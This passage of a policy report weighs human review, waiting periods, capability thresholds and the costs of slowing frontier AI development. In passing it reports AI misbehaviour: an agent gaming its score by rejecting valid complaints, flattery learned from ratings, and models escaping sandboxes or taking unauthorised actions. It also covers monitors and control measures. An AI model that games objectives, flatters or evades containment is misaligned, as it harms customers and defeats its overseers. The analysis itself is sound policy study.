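A second person helps only a little if both are inattentive. If two reviewers each missed 86% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and made their mistakes independently, both would approve about 75% of them. Trained staff comparing faces may do far better, but the law's protection depends on how well each of them checks.

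Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

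Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by adding an employee who approves everything. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

California's new law is also meant to prevent people from approving automated decisions without checking them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader version the year before. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, from July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's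 output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that identifies an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer finds in the employee's file that the absences were protected leave, the employer can't use the software's output to fire them.

The law does not define "primarily", and it lets the reviewer rely on the same data that the system used. A reviewer who only rereads the time cards could repeat the system's mistake. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version was stricter and required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation".

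Ben Green raised a more general objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. He argued that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm.

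His objection is strongest against rules that require only a person's involvement. It applies less to California's rule, which specifies what the reviewer must establish and sets a consequence if they fail. It would still be worth testing reviewers with planted errors before trusting them with decisions about people's jobs.

### Turning refusals into a better objective

Refusing an action blocks it but doesn't change the agent's objective. Suppose the shop's complaints agent proposes to reject a valid complaint, and a reviewer refuses. The next day it proposes to reject another, because closing complaints still raises its score. The reviewer could keep refusing for months without changing how the agent is scored.

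To correct the objective, the shop has to record the reason for each refusal and assign someone to look for patterns. That person might see that most refusals concern customers with a valid claim, and change the objective to count only complaints that customers agree the shop has resolved. The shop can then give the revised agent the old cases and check whether it still proposes the same rejections.

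Anthropic has done something similar with its classifier. It tuned the classifier using the 52 overeager actions in its test set, which came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. This improved the check on Claude's actions but did not revise the objective that leads Claude to propose them.

Developers have to be more careful when they train models on approvals. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired reviewer accepts a confident explanation and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success. Training on such approvals can reward explanations that people accept quickly, much as users' ratings probably rewarded flattery in GPT-4o. If reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw would be labeled acceptable in the training data. Before training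 on approvals, a developer should ask rested, independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample to see how many were mistakes.

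## Waiting between one model and the next

Staged releases, autonomy caps and approvals limit what people and agents can do with an existing model. Developers can also slow the step from one model to the next, which begins well before a public release. Staff use a new model inside the company to write code, run experiments and analyze results, and some of that work goes into its successor. A fault in the new model's objective can therefore influence the successor before any customer can report it.

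At the start of November 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models of this kind. Their training had ended in July, August–September and September–October, and staff were already using them in research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

If this continues, a model may eventually build its successor with no human involvement, which is full *recursive self-improvement*. People would then have no regular opportunity to revise an objective before the next model inherits it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that no model can yet build its successor without people but that one may be able to "in the near future", according to a Reuters report in Global News.

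### How much AI speeds up its own development

Anthropic invited METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, to study how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

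METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that share very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI.

Anthropic had published lower estimates itself. In September, it estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It gave a figure of 1.7 times in the documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

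Also in September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February (cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development acknowledges that the company used its own models to produce these ratings. The 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, whereas METR estimated how fast the results improve. METR found that most of the gain still came from AI assisting researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

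METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

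Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

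OpenAI describes its own acceleration differently. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company's progress in the first stage of training sped up sharply in 2026, mostly because of long-term research and investment in computing. He credits automation with a smaller part, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Both accounts may be right, since the two companies measured different things.

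### What OpenAI paused in August and September

In August, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In this stage, a developer trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, published in September. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company moved resources to safety. The pause did not stop releases for long, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra six days after the large run restarted.

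The September pause was broader. After a model in training got onto the internet without permission, OpenAI stopped that training run. The Press Trust of India reported that month that OpenAI then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Those terms still allowed work on less capable models and use of the most capable ones without tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI gave no date and would decide for itself whether it had met that condition.

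It is unclear whether this pause has fully ended. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, write about it in the past tense in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, but don't mention a restart. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November with new alignment results, so it had very likely resumed some evaluation by then. The release doesn't show whether OpenAI had resumed training its most capable unreleased models.

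### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic put off *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay that gives a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. If the delay is exactly six weeks, Anthropic must have planned to start on 20 November or later.

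Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei denies that an incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. It has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

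A second measure applies after training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that if a new model "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the rule experimental and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

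The exemption is useful because a new model can help people find its own faults, and a ban on all use would leave them with less to study. But safety work can also make a model more capable. For example, OpenAI trained its long-running model to retain its instructions, which made it safer and probably also better at long tasks. Under Anthropic's rule, staff could do that kind of work with a new model on the first day.

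Developers also need to define when the 14 days begin. A reader raised this problem on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in response to a proposal that only AIs trained at least nine months earlier be allowed to do AI research. A company may keep adjusting a model for months, so it could choose a convenient date to count as the end of training. The rule would also have to cover copies saved during training, or staff could put an almost finished model to work before the wait starts.

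According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, before any frontier developer uses a much more capable model to build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls halting development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers should slow down enough to make AI safely.

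The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long such a wait should be. The developers took 9, 83 and at least 88 days just to tell the affected organizations. If each harm had begun on the first day of a wait, 14 or 60 days would have been long enough for only the first notification, and 90 days barely long enough for all three. But a limit on research use would not have prevented these incidents, which happened during training and testing.

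### How far a wait reduces the number of generations

Suppose each generation of models takes $C$ days to develop, and all work on the next one stops for a wait of $W$ days. The number of generations per year is then

$$g = \frac{365}{C + W}.$$

A waiting period has its largest effect when development is fastest. With a 120-day development cycle, a 14-day wait cuts the number of model generations a year from 3.0 to 2.7, or by about a tenth. If automation shortens the cycle to 30 days, the same wait cuts the number from 12.2 to 8.3, or by almost a third. A 90-day wait would reduce it to 3.0, the same as a company with a 120-day cycle and no wait.

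In practice, work on the successor wouldn't stop. People would continue with older models, at some fraction $f$ of the speed they could reach with the new one. During the wait they would complete $fW$ days' worth of work, so a generation would take

$$C + (1-f)W \ \text{ days if } fW < C, \qquad \frac{C}{f} \ \text{ days otherwise.}$$

In the second case, they finish the successor before the wait ends, and a longer wait makes no difference. The table compares a complete stop with work at half speed.

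| Wait | 120-day cycle, work stops | 120-day cycle, half speed | 30-day cycle, work stops | 30-day cycle, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 a year | 3.0 a year | 12.2 a year | 12.2 a year |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

The real fraction is probably higher than half at present. On METR's central estimates, recent AI has made Anthropic's research about two-thirds faster (2.0 divided by 1.2). Several models contributed to that gain, so temporarily losing only the newest one should slow research much less than losing them all. If older models allow 80% of full speed, a 90-day wait reduces the number of generations from 3.0 to 2.6. With a 30-day cycle, waits of 60 and 90 days both leave 9.7 of the 12.2 generations.

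Waiting between models would slow progress more if each new model were far better at research than the last, because people would then get little done with the older ones. Amodei fears this kind of runaway progress, so his proposal could have little effect today but a large one later.

The length of a cycle is also uncertain. The three unreleased models at Anthropic finished training roughly one to two months apart, but developers work on several models at once, so the gap between two finishing dates can be much shorter than the time either model took to develop. A company could also respond to a wait by making each generation a larger advance, and progress would then slow by less than the drop in the number of generations.

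### Limits based on capability

A waiting period ends after a set number of days, even if nobody has learned anything about the model. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit. Developers would agree not to pass a set level of capability until people had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior.

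To measure capability, he suggests *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. The text is divided into $N$ *tokens* (words or parts of words), and the model gives a probability $p_i$ to each token that actually comes next. Then

$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i.$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The next table converts OpenAI's scores, assuming they use natural logarithms. The probabilities are geometric averages.

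| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | Ability that OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Pachocki argues for this measure on the grounds that small improvements in prediction have repeatedly brought abilities nobody had planned. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't say which, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also thinks that AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than it could improve alignment and monitoring. A limit on perplexity would apply before people had discovered what the new model could do.

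Altman and Brockman adopted the idea eight days later. They want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, measured by perplexity and other evaluations. The main condition for passing the first threshold would be that people can monitor what the models do. They also want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman expects monitoring and alignment to be the main constraints at first, and society to decide later how much smarter than people AI should become (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

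Neither proposal gives a number for the first threshold. Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses in the measure:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
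- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text can't be predicted.

Scores are also hard to compare when models divide text differently. Mint's *Explained* points out that two models' scores are comparable only if they use the same text and divide it into the same tokens. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.8 per token, while another divides it into 200 and averages 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200 and predict the passage equally well, yet only the second appears to be safely above a limit of 0.9. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They would still need a shared test text, and OpenAI's published scores come from its private code, which outsiders can't use.

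Later thresholds are hard to space out because the lowest possible score is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable error if that lowest score is 0.30, but 38% if it is 0.60.

Developers could also stay within the limit without serving its purpose. A company that had reached the threshold could put its effort into reinforcement learning and reasoning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity score. Perplexity would then be a proxy objective for caution that omits the most dangerous advances. OpenAI's plan to use other evaluations as well partly addresses this, but those tests have to detect abilities nobody has seen before. Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

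Measuring tasks directly would avoid some of this. The post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. If two months means about 330 working hours, a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months would reach that threshold in about a year and a half. METR would need much longer tasks to measure a horizon that long.

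Who judges whether a threshold has been crossed may matter as much as where the threshold is set. Thezvi notes that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment of where it stood.

### What the companies did with the time

A delay between models, like a slow release, helps only if people use the time. OpenAI used its August pause to set its 30-minute target for alerts and describe the monitoring behind it. For September, Altman and Brockman mention safety and security work but don't list it. The alignment results for GPT-6.2 Astra, released after that pause began, would not show whether OpenAI had made its sandboxes harder to escape, which was the more urgent problem.

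Anthropic says that it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and moved its most sensitive models to more restricted computing clusters. It says it also reassigned dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, with more than 100 to follow. The number of issues is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many remain. Much of this work protects the model from theft, which is valuable but doesn't help anyone find what the model's objective leaves out. The staff who moved to alignment could help more with that, particularly if they stay there after January.

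Some critics doubt that the delay changed anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. The finishing dates of its unreleased models are consistent with this but don't confirm it. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic is also making other sacrifices, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety work.

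Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. But it accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock market prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus can't show how well Anthropic used the time.

The 14-day rule is even harder to check from outside. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether a piece of work counts as safety research. But according to Tech Trenches, he does not say in his essay that anyone will verify the wait, record which computing jobs use the new model or publish that record. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's, could verify the wait and record the jobs. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

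METR's earlier work suggests that an outside reviewer can be properly critical. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. The November study shows the limits of an outside reviewer's access, since METR could publish only part of the data it saw.

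Before a wait begins, the developer could list what people must find out about the new model, and extend the wait if they haven't found it out by the end. This would make it easier to judge whether the wait was well used. The length of the wait determines what can go on the list. In 14 days, staff could repeat their safety tests and review how the model behaved in training. An eight-week study of whether users become dependent on the model would need a wait of at least 60 days, and even that would leave only four days to analyze the results. The study would also need volunteers from outside the company, so the developer would have to give a small group access to the model while still not using it to work on its successor.

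## What a slowdown costs the company that slows

A company that holds back a model still pays for its staff and computers while its rivals carry on. Its other losses depend on how it slows down. A staged rollout delays sales, and an autonomy cap rules out some tasks. Human sign-off adds wages and waiting time, and a pause or waiting period gives up part of the company's lead. Comparing these losses requires a way to estimate how much money a delay costs.

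### Pricing a delay

The simplest way to estimate a slowdown's effect on a company is to compare the delay with the company's *lead*, the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival. Amodei wrote in November that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. He called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay is nearly half the lead.

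| Delay | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| 6 weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 90 days | 99% | 49% | 25% |
| 4 months | All of it | 67% | 33% |

These shares assume that the company stops completely while its rivals keep going. In practice, the company often continues some of its work. Anthropic continued small-scale research during its delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

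Leads are also hard to measure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China 6 to 7 months behind, near the bottom of Amodei's range. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and released them publicly in June. Its lead in that skill lasted about eight months, but it could sell the models widely for only the last four.

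To turn a delay into money, let $r$ be the extra revenue a new model brings in each month, beyond what the company would have earned from its older models. Suppose rivals match the model $L$ months after the company could first have released it, and the extra revenue then ends. A delay of $d$ months costs

$$r \times \min(d, L).$$

*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) reports that Anthropic had unaudited revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If we assume that a new model would raise that by 10% for as long as it stayed ahead, a three-month lead would be worth about $1.7 billion, and a six-week delay would lose about $770 million of it.

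The loss is smaller if rivals need the new model to catch up. ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as "drafting", like a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save effort. For example, they can train on the answers of US models or adopt methods that US developers have shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If each month of delay also sets rivals back by a fraction $k$ of a month, the cost falls to $r(1-k)d$, as long as some of the lead remains. With $k = 0.5$, the six-week delay costs about $390 million. For US rivals that develop their own frontier models, $k$ is probably closer to zero.

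An advantage may also fade gradually instead of ending on one day. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of benchmark leads at 6 to 12 months. If the extra revenue fades at the same rate, a six-week delay costs only 8% to 15% of it. PitchBook adds that the cost of switching suppliers outlasts a benchmark lead. This helps a company that slows down keep its existing customers, but makes it harder to win over new ones who chose a rival during the delay.

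### Sales that a staged rollout delays

The best-documented case is Mythos. On 21 October 2026, Amodei replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized Anthropic's conduct. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. One was keeping Mythos from the public until June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. If "several" means six, a four-month delay would be two-thirds of the lead.

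Amodei said that withholding Mythos for four months had given many companies time to prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities, according to ifeng's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). But he was defending his company against a critic and had reason to emphasize its sacrifices.

R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of computing power probably contributed to the delay, along with safety concerns. Anthropic's chatbot had been available only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, and the company had just stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software. A developer that lacks the computing power to serve a model to everyone loses less by withholding it.

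The delay in releasing Mythos did no obvious damage to Anthropic's revenue. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, though the public had no access to a Mythos-class model until 9 June. Growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when paying customers did have access. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slower growth mainly to how well Anthropic's models worked in practice compared with its rivals', since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and found OpenAI's Astra impressive. Revenue might have grown even faster if Mythos had been released earlier, so these figures can't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, but they do suggest that other things mattered more to sales that year.

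A gradual release costs less than withholding a model from everyone. If all customers would spend the same amount, a developer that gives 5% of them access for two weeks and 25% for the next two forgoes 95% and then 75% of the extra revenue. It loses as much as it would by delaying the whole release for 3.4 weeks. Offering the model first to the customers who would pay most reduces the loss further, but those customers may use it differently from everyone else.

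A company that withholds a function can lose sales for much longer than a stage lasts. Amodei said that Anthropic's biology safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company.

### Tasks that an autonomy cap prevents

A time limit costs the company little on short jobs. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, a one-hour limit would have cut short fewer than one turn in a thousand. But those turns may account for much more than a thousandth of revenue, because long runs use more computing power and customers often pay by use.

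On long jobs, a cap works like a price increase. In the earlier example, a 16-hour task has 15 interim checks of ten minutes each. If the customer's staff cost $60 an hour, the checks add $150 to the customer's cost. A rival without the cap can charge up to $150 more for the same work and still win the customer, unless the customer values the checks. Some will, particularly if they would have to pay for the agent's mistakes.

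Monitoring can replace some fixed limits, as in OpenAI's long-running model, but it uses computing power. OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That is 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and it varies considerably with the workload, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. The figure does not mean that OpenAI has devoted 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to safety.

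Inexpensive detectors check a model's internal activity token by token and pass anything suspicious to AI agents, which investigate further. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever Astra runs, and during reinforcement learning and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

If half of a company's computing power goes to running monitored models, and those models come to need 20% more, the company's total needs rise by 10%. If it can't get more chips and the supply for monitored work is fixed, it can do only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of that work.

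### Wages and waiting for approval

In the earlier staffing example, 200 agents needed 75 reviewers when every request went to a person, and two when only the consequential ones did. If each reviewer is paid $60 an hour, review costs $22.50 for each hour an agent runs in the first case and 60 cents in the second.

Agents also lose working time. With six 3-minute reviews an hour, each agent waits at least 18 minutes of every hour, compared with less than a minute on average with the short list. A company that requires approval for everything gives up almost a third of its agents' time on top of paying reviewers' wages, so rivals can easily undercut it. Requiring approval only for consequential actions takes so little time and money that competition is a weak excuse for not doing it.

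These figures depend on the assumed wages and review times, and they leave out losses caused by late answers. If a customer-service agent waits five minutes for permission to issue a refund, the review costs the shop very little in wages, but the customer may leave before it is finished.

### What pauses and waiting periods give up

A waiting period can set a company back more than a single delay of the same length because it recurs with every model generation. Suppose one company waits 90 days after each model while its rivals don't. With the earlier example's 120-day cycle and research at 80% of full speed during the wait, it loses 18 days of progress per wait and falls behind by 47 days a year. It would lose a three-month lead in just under two years. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, on the same assumptions, it would fall behind by only about 8 days a year.

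A pause also takes people away from other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the summer and stopped developing some new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic later reassigned dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that work on reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models, according to Mynavi News.

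Brockman said OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

The wages are small compared with the sales the company might lose. If an engineer costs $1 million a year, 150 engineers cost about $17 million over six weeks, compared with $770 million in the example of a delayed model. Losing whatever those engineers would have built matters more than their wages. Some of the security work also protects the company's business, so the company would have had to pay for part of it anyway.

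OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Altman and Brockman cite the pause as an argument for shared standards, which would place a similar burden on their rivals, so they had an interest in stressing that cost. The claim is still plausible, because a broad halt to training and testing affects every model a company has in development.

### What Anthropic told its investors

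Anthropic had to describe the risks of slowing down in its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling stock to the public. The company warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it trailing competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches quotes a similar passage, where Anthropic says safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

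Companies list many possible problems in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings are good evidence that Anthropic considers such a loss possible, but not of how large it would be. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* reports that Anthropic said in an earlier draft that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, though it believed the market would reward reliable and secure systems. The article adds that Anthropic had previously said it devoted 6% of its computing power to safety.

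The S-1 also shows why restricting a model's use inside the company could be expensive. Anthropic says that its models write "a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If he is right, delaying a public release would cost Anthropic some sales, but delaying a model's use in research would slow the work that its future products depend on.

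Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days. This may be partly because, by the company's calculation, a much longer wait that applied to nobody else could put the whole company at risk.

### The costs side by side

| Method | Measured | Company claims | Estimates from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | About four months between Anthropic's first Mythos-class models and public release | A "significant chunk" of Anthropic's lead (Amodei) | 3.4 weeks of extra revenue for two weeks at 5% of customers and two at 25% |
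| Autonomy cap | A one-hour limit affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 Claude Code turns | Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power of the models it watches (OpenAI) | $150 in staff time on a 16-hour task |
| Human sign-off | No cost data | No figure | 60 cents to $22.50 per agent-hour |
| Pause or waiting period | Two weeks without some training at OpenAI; about 150 engineers moved at Anthropic | A "real competitive cost" (OpenAI); possible loss of revenue and capability gains (Anthropic) | $390–770 million for six weeks; 47 days of progress a year for a repeated 90-day wait |

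Even the measured quantities come from the companies themselves, and they are measures of time, people or tasks rather than lost profit. Measuring lost profit would require knowing what the company would have earned without the delay.

### What the share price can't show

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei confirmed the six-week delay. They were up 15.9% from the previous Friday, which added about $190 billion to the company's market value. The rise could mean that investors thought the delay cost nothing, or even that they liked it.

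Investors had other reasons to buy the stock that day. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* mentions reports of an upcoming Anthropic announcement about encryption, speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations, and the addition of the stock to MSCI's global indexes at the close of trading. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

Investors had also had a chance to take the delay into account, because Anthropic had mentioned it in its S-1 before the shares began trading on 19 November.

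Anthropic's shares were also volatile. They ended their first day 13% below their opening price, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*. They then fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and recovered to $91.88 by the 27th, a rise of 24% in the days before Amodei published his essay. A loss of $770 million is about 0.05% of a company worth $1.42 trillion, which is too small to detect in a stock that moves by 16% in a day.

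### The costs of not slowing down

Some of the costs above result from earlier haste. OpenAI's security sprint followed an attack by its own agents. Four test incidents, in which models reached outside systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, led Anthropic to suspend some cybersecurity evaluations before release and pause its riskier training environments. If both companies had contained these models properly beforehand, they might have avoided some of these interruptions. A company that slows down early can also choose a convenient time, whereas an incident may stop its work just before a launch.

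Governments may also intervene. In June, the White House shut down Anthropic's flagship models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. The article describes this as a crisis of Anthropic's own making, after the company had spent months warning of AI's dangers. The case shows how costly a forced withdrawal could be, but gives little reason to think that more caution would always prevent one.

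Faster development also increases the chance of missing a flaw. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledges in its S-1 that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that flaws could carry over from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". A company that finds such a flaw late may have to repair several generations of models.

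To compare these costs with those of a delay, suppose the delay costs $c$ and reduces the probability of an incident by $\Delta p$. If the incident would cost the company $D$, the delay pays for itself when

$$\Delta p \times D > c.$$

If a delay costs $770 million and an incident would cost $20 billion, the delay has to lower the probability of the incident by at least 3.9 percentage points to justify its cost. Nobody can estimate such a change precisely, but a company can ask whether the work it plans to do during the delay could plausibly achieve it.

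The company's figure for $D$ will usually be too low, because it includes harm to other people only if the company has to pay for it. In a catastrophe, victims could not recover more than the company and its insurers have. Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover such losses. A delay can therefore be worthwhile for society even when the company that chooses it loses money.

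### People who wait for the benefits

Delays also harm people who would have benefited from the model sooner. OpenAI gives scientific discovery, new treatments and defense against cyberattacks as reasons to keep building more capable AI. Suppose a model helps researchers develop a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. If a six-week delay in the model causes an equally long delay in the treatment, about 1,150 more people die.

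Patients may not experience the full delay. A treatment still needs clinical trials and approval, and researchers can do some of the early work with existing models. If choosing a drug candidate takes six weeks longer, but the trial couldn't have begun until a hospital had recruited its patients, the treatment won't reach patients any later. The delay matters most when the work is waiting only for a model.

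The harm also depends on what the developer delays. The strict biology safeguards Amodei described may frustrate researchers who don't intend to make a weapon, while delaying a better programming agent has little effect on patients in the short term. Vetted access can reduce the harm by letting medical researchers use functions that remain closed to the public.

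## Whether slowdowns last under commercial competition

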